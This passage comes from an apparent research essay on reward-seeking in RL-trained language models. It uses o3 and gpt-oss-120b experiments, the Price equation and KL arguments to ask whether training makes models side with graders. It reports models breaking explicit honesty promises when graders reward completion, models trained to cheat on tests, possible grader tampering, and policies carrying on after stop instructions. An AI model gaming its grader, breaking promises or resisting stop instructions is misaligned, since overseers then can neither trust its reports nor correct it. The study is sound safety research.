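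To separate them, the team fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented articles, memos and transcripts, about 20 million tokens for each copy. In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, these preferences are the other way round. The documents never show AI models acting on the preferences, so a change in behaviour can't be simple imitation. If the first copy uses comprehensions at rate $R_1$ and the second at rate $R_2$, the measure is the gap in log-odds,

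$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

which is positive when the model sides with the grader. An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference and failed, because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

The team applied the method to checkpoints from an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during the run, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Gaps between the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) changed comparatively little.

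Another test had higher stakes. The model had made an explicit promise of honesty and could complete its task by breaking it. The documents described either a grader that rewards completion and leaders who value honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
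| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate to well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

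The finding may not hold for every RL run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and o3 presumably went through far more RL, so both results could be right.

One of the team's checks on the method comes closer to the direct test than the o3 results do. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each version sided with the party it had learned to please. But the team did not compare different anchors, so the check can't show whether a looser one would make behaviour easier to redirect.

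### Why a trait spreads during RL

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more RL because it is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research try to make such arguments quantitative. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several RL pipelines and models.

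*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related tool, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ score how strongly a response shows a trait, and let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which one update multiplies the response's probability. If the scores stay fixed, the average trait level $T$ changes by

$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t,s).$$

Suppose half of all responses pass the verifier, and one update multiplies the probability of each passing response by 1.2 and each failing response by 0.8. A trait that appears in 10% of responses stays at 10% if it is equally common among passing and failing responses. If four fifths of the responses with the trait pass, it rises to 11.2%, whether or not the trait helped them pass. In the paper's toy model, the researchers changed only which responses carried the trait, so runs had identical reward curves but different trait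 curves.

Neither tool by itself predicts which traits will dominate. *Physics of RL* offers the hypothesis that more diverse RL makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely to emerge, and supports it with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking dominates if the environments are diverse enough, however rare it is at the start. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

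A rough calculation shows where such a line could come from. Under the exact gradient, the push toward a response is proportional to how often the policy already gives it. A trick that works in one environment gets this push only there, while a general strategy gets it in every environment if the learning carries over. If the trick starts at 10% in its own environment and the general strategy starts at 0.1% everywhere, the general strategy gets the larger total push once there are more than 100 environments. A general strategy that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments.

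### A reward-seeking model is not a retargetable process

Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin but that learned to run to the right instead. Had the coin always been on the left in training, the agent would presumably have learned to run left. The training process is therefore retargetable, but the finished agent does not seek reward, and moving the coin after training would not redirect it.

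Suppose every rearrangement of the reward produces a model that works out what its grader will score highly. These models would behave differently on the trained tasks because their rewards differ, but they might all tamper with the grader if given the chance. Developers could not prevent that outcome by rearranging the task rewards, because every version reinforces the same strategy.

A reward-seeking model can still be retargetable in a second sense, in which the finished policy replaces the training process and $\theta$ stands for the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. If the policy's choices depend only on believed rewards, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to it, and the policy favours the larger set of outcomes under most rearrangements of those beliefs. The late o3 checkpoint partly meets this condition in the promise test, since swapping its beliefs usually swapped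 its choice.

To repair the coin agent, developers can change where the coin appears and train it again. But Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may only teach a reward-seeker what graders reward in that particular setting.

### Where distance and retargetability part

A policy can stay close to its prior and still come from a highly retargetable process. If the agent's prior gave stopping 40% and each way of carrying on 30%, then at β = 0.5 a reward for B1 would raise the probability of B1 to 76%, with a KL divergence from the prior of only 0.45 nats. The agent would most likely carry on under two of the three rewards. With the original prior of 98%, 1% and 1%, it would most likely stop under all three at the same β. Broader pretraining can therefore make a process more retargetable while the KL penalty stays the same.

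Losing diversity moves a model further from its pretrained starting point, but also makes its behaviour harder to change again. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies the collapse of strategies in RLVR, derives an equation in which a response's probability changes in proportion to its current value, apart from sampling noise. A new reward therefore has little effect on the probability of a response that has become very rare.

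Suppose training on B1 raises its probability to 98% and leaves 1% each for stopping and B2. The policy is then 4.45 nats from the prior. If training continues until stopping and B2 each have a probability of one in a million, the distance rises by only 0.16 nats. However, B2 would then be much harder to recover if the developers began rewarding it instead. In a choice between two responses, with small exact gradient steps, raising one response's probability to 50% takes about 9,000 times as many steps from one in a million as from 1%. GRPO's normalised advantages would reduce the number of steps, but the run would first have to sample B2.

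A fixed penalty can prevent this loss. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy when B1 is rewarded still gives B2 a probability of 0.4%, so a later run could find B2 quickly. Dropping the penalty may make the first stage of training easier to redirect and the second stage harder. An auditor of a pipeline with several RL stages should run the test from each stage's starting checkpoint.

The reward may also determine what the policy does on trained tasks while the prior determines what it does elsewhere. In the earlier example of learning that carries over between prompts, training never included an instruction to stop and, at β = 0.1, barely changed the response to one. For the same run, a test on the training tasks would correctly show that the reward controls the outcome, and a test on instructions to stop would correctly show the stubborn rule. The test therefore needs held-out prompts, especially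 for safety behaviour that the reward does not score.

### Rewards that developers would really use

Counting rearrangements gives each one equal weight, but developers choose rewards they expect to produce good results and discard many that turn out badly. If nine in ten of the rewards they would use favour stopping, a process that follows the reward perfectly will carry on in only one case in ten, even though two of the three rearrangements favour carrying on. The theorem is compatible with this objection, since it counts only rearrangements within the set of allowed rewards. If nobody would reward carrying on after an instruction to stop, that set contains a single reward and there are no rearrangements to count.

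I find this objection sound as far as forecasting goes.

Real rewards can also favour gaining power, however. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Someone who wants a working product may also reward gathering resources or keeping a process running, and a policy that values these things as ends in themselves will tend to keep its options open. Agent training also mostly rewards finishing tasks, which usually requires the agent to carry on. The real distribution of rewards could therefore favour B more strongly than the two-to-one count does.

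The best reply to the objection is that developers make mistakes. Suppose they always intend to reward stopping, but in 5% of projects a flaw gives carrying on a higher reward. A process that behaves like the stubborn rule still stops in every project. A fully retargetable one carries on in that 5%, because it follows the reward the developers wrote rather than the one they meant. The argument requires only that some flaws favour B and get past the developers' checks, not that rewards are spread evenly over an orbit.

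The direct test may work better with reward flaws that have occurred in practice, such as a length bonus that outweighed correctness or a cache that exposed the answer. Developers could collect these flaws from their past runs and train matched runs with and without each one. Weighting the results by how often each kind of flaw occurs would give an estimate for real projects, though it would miss undiscovered flaws.
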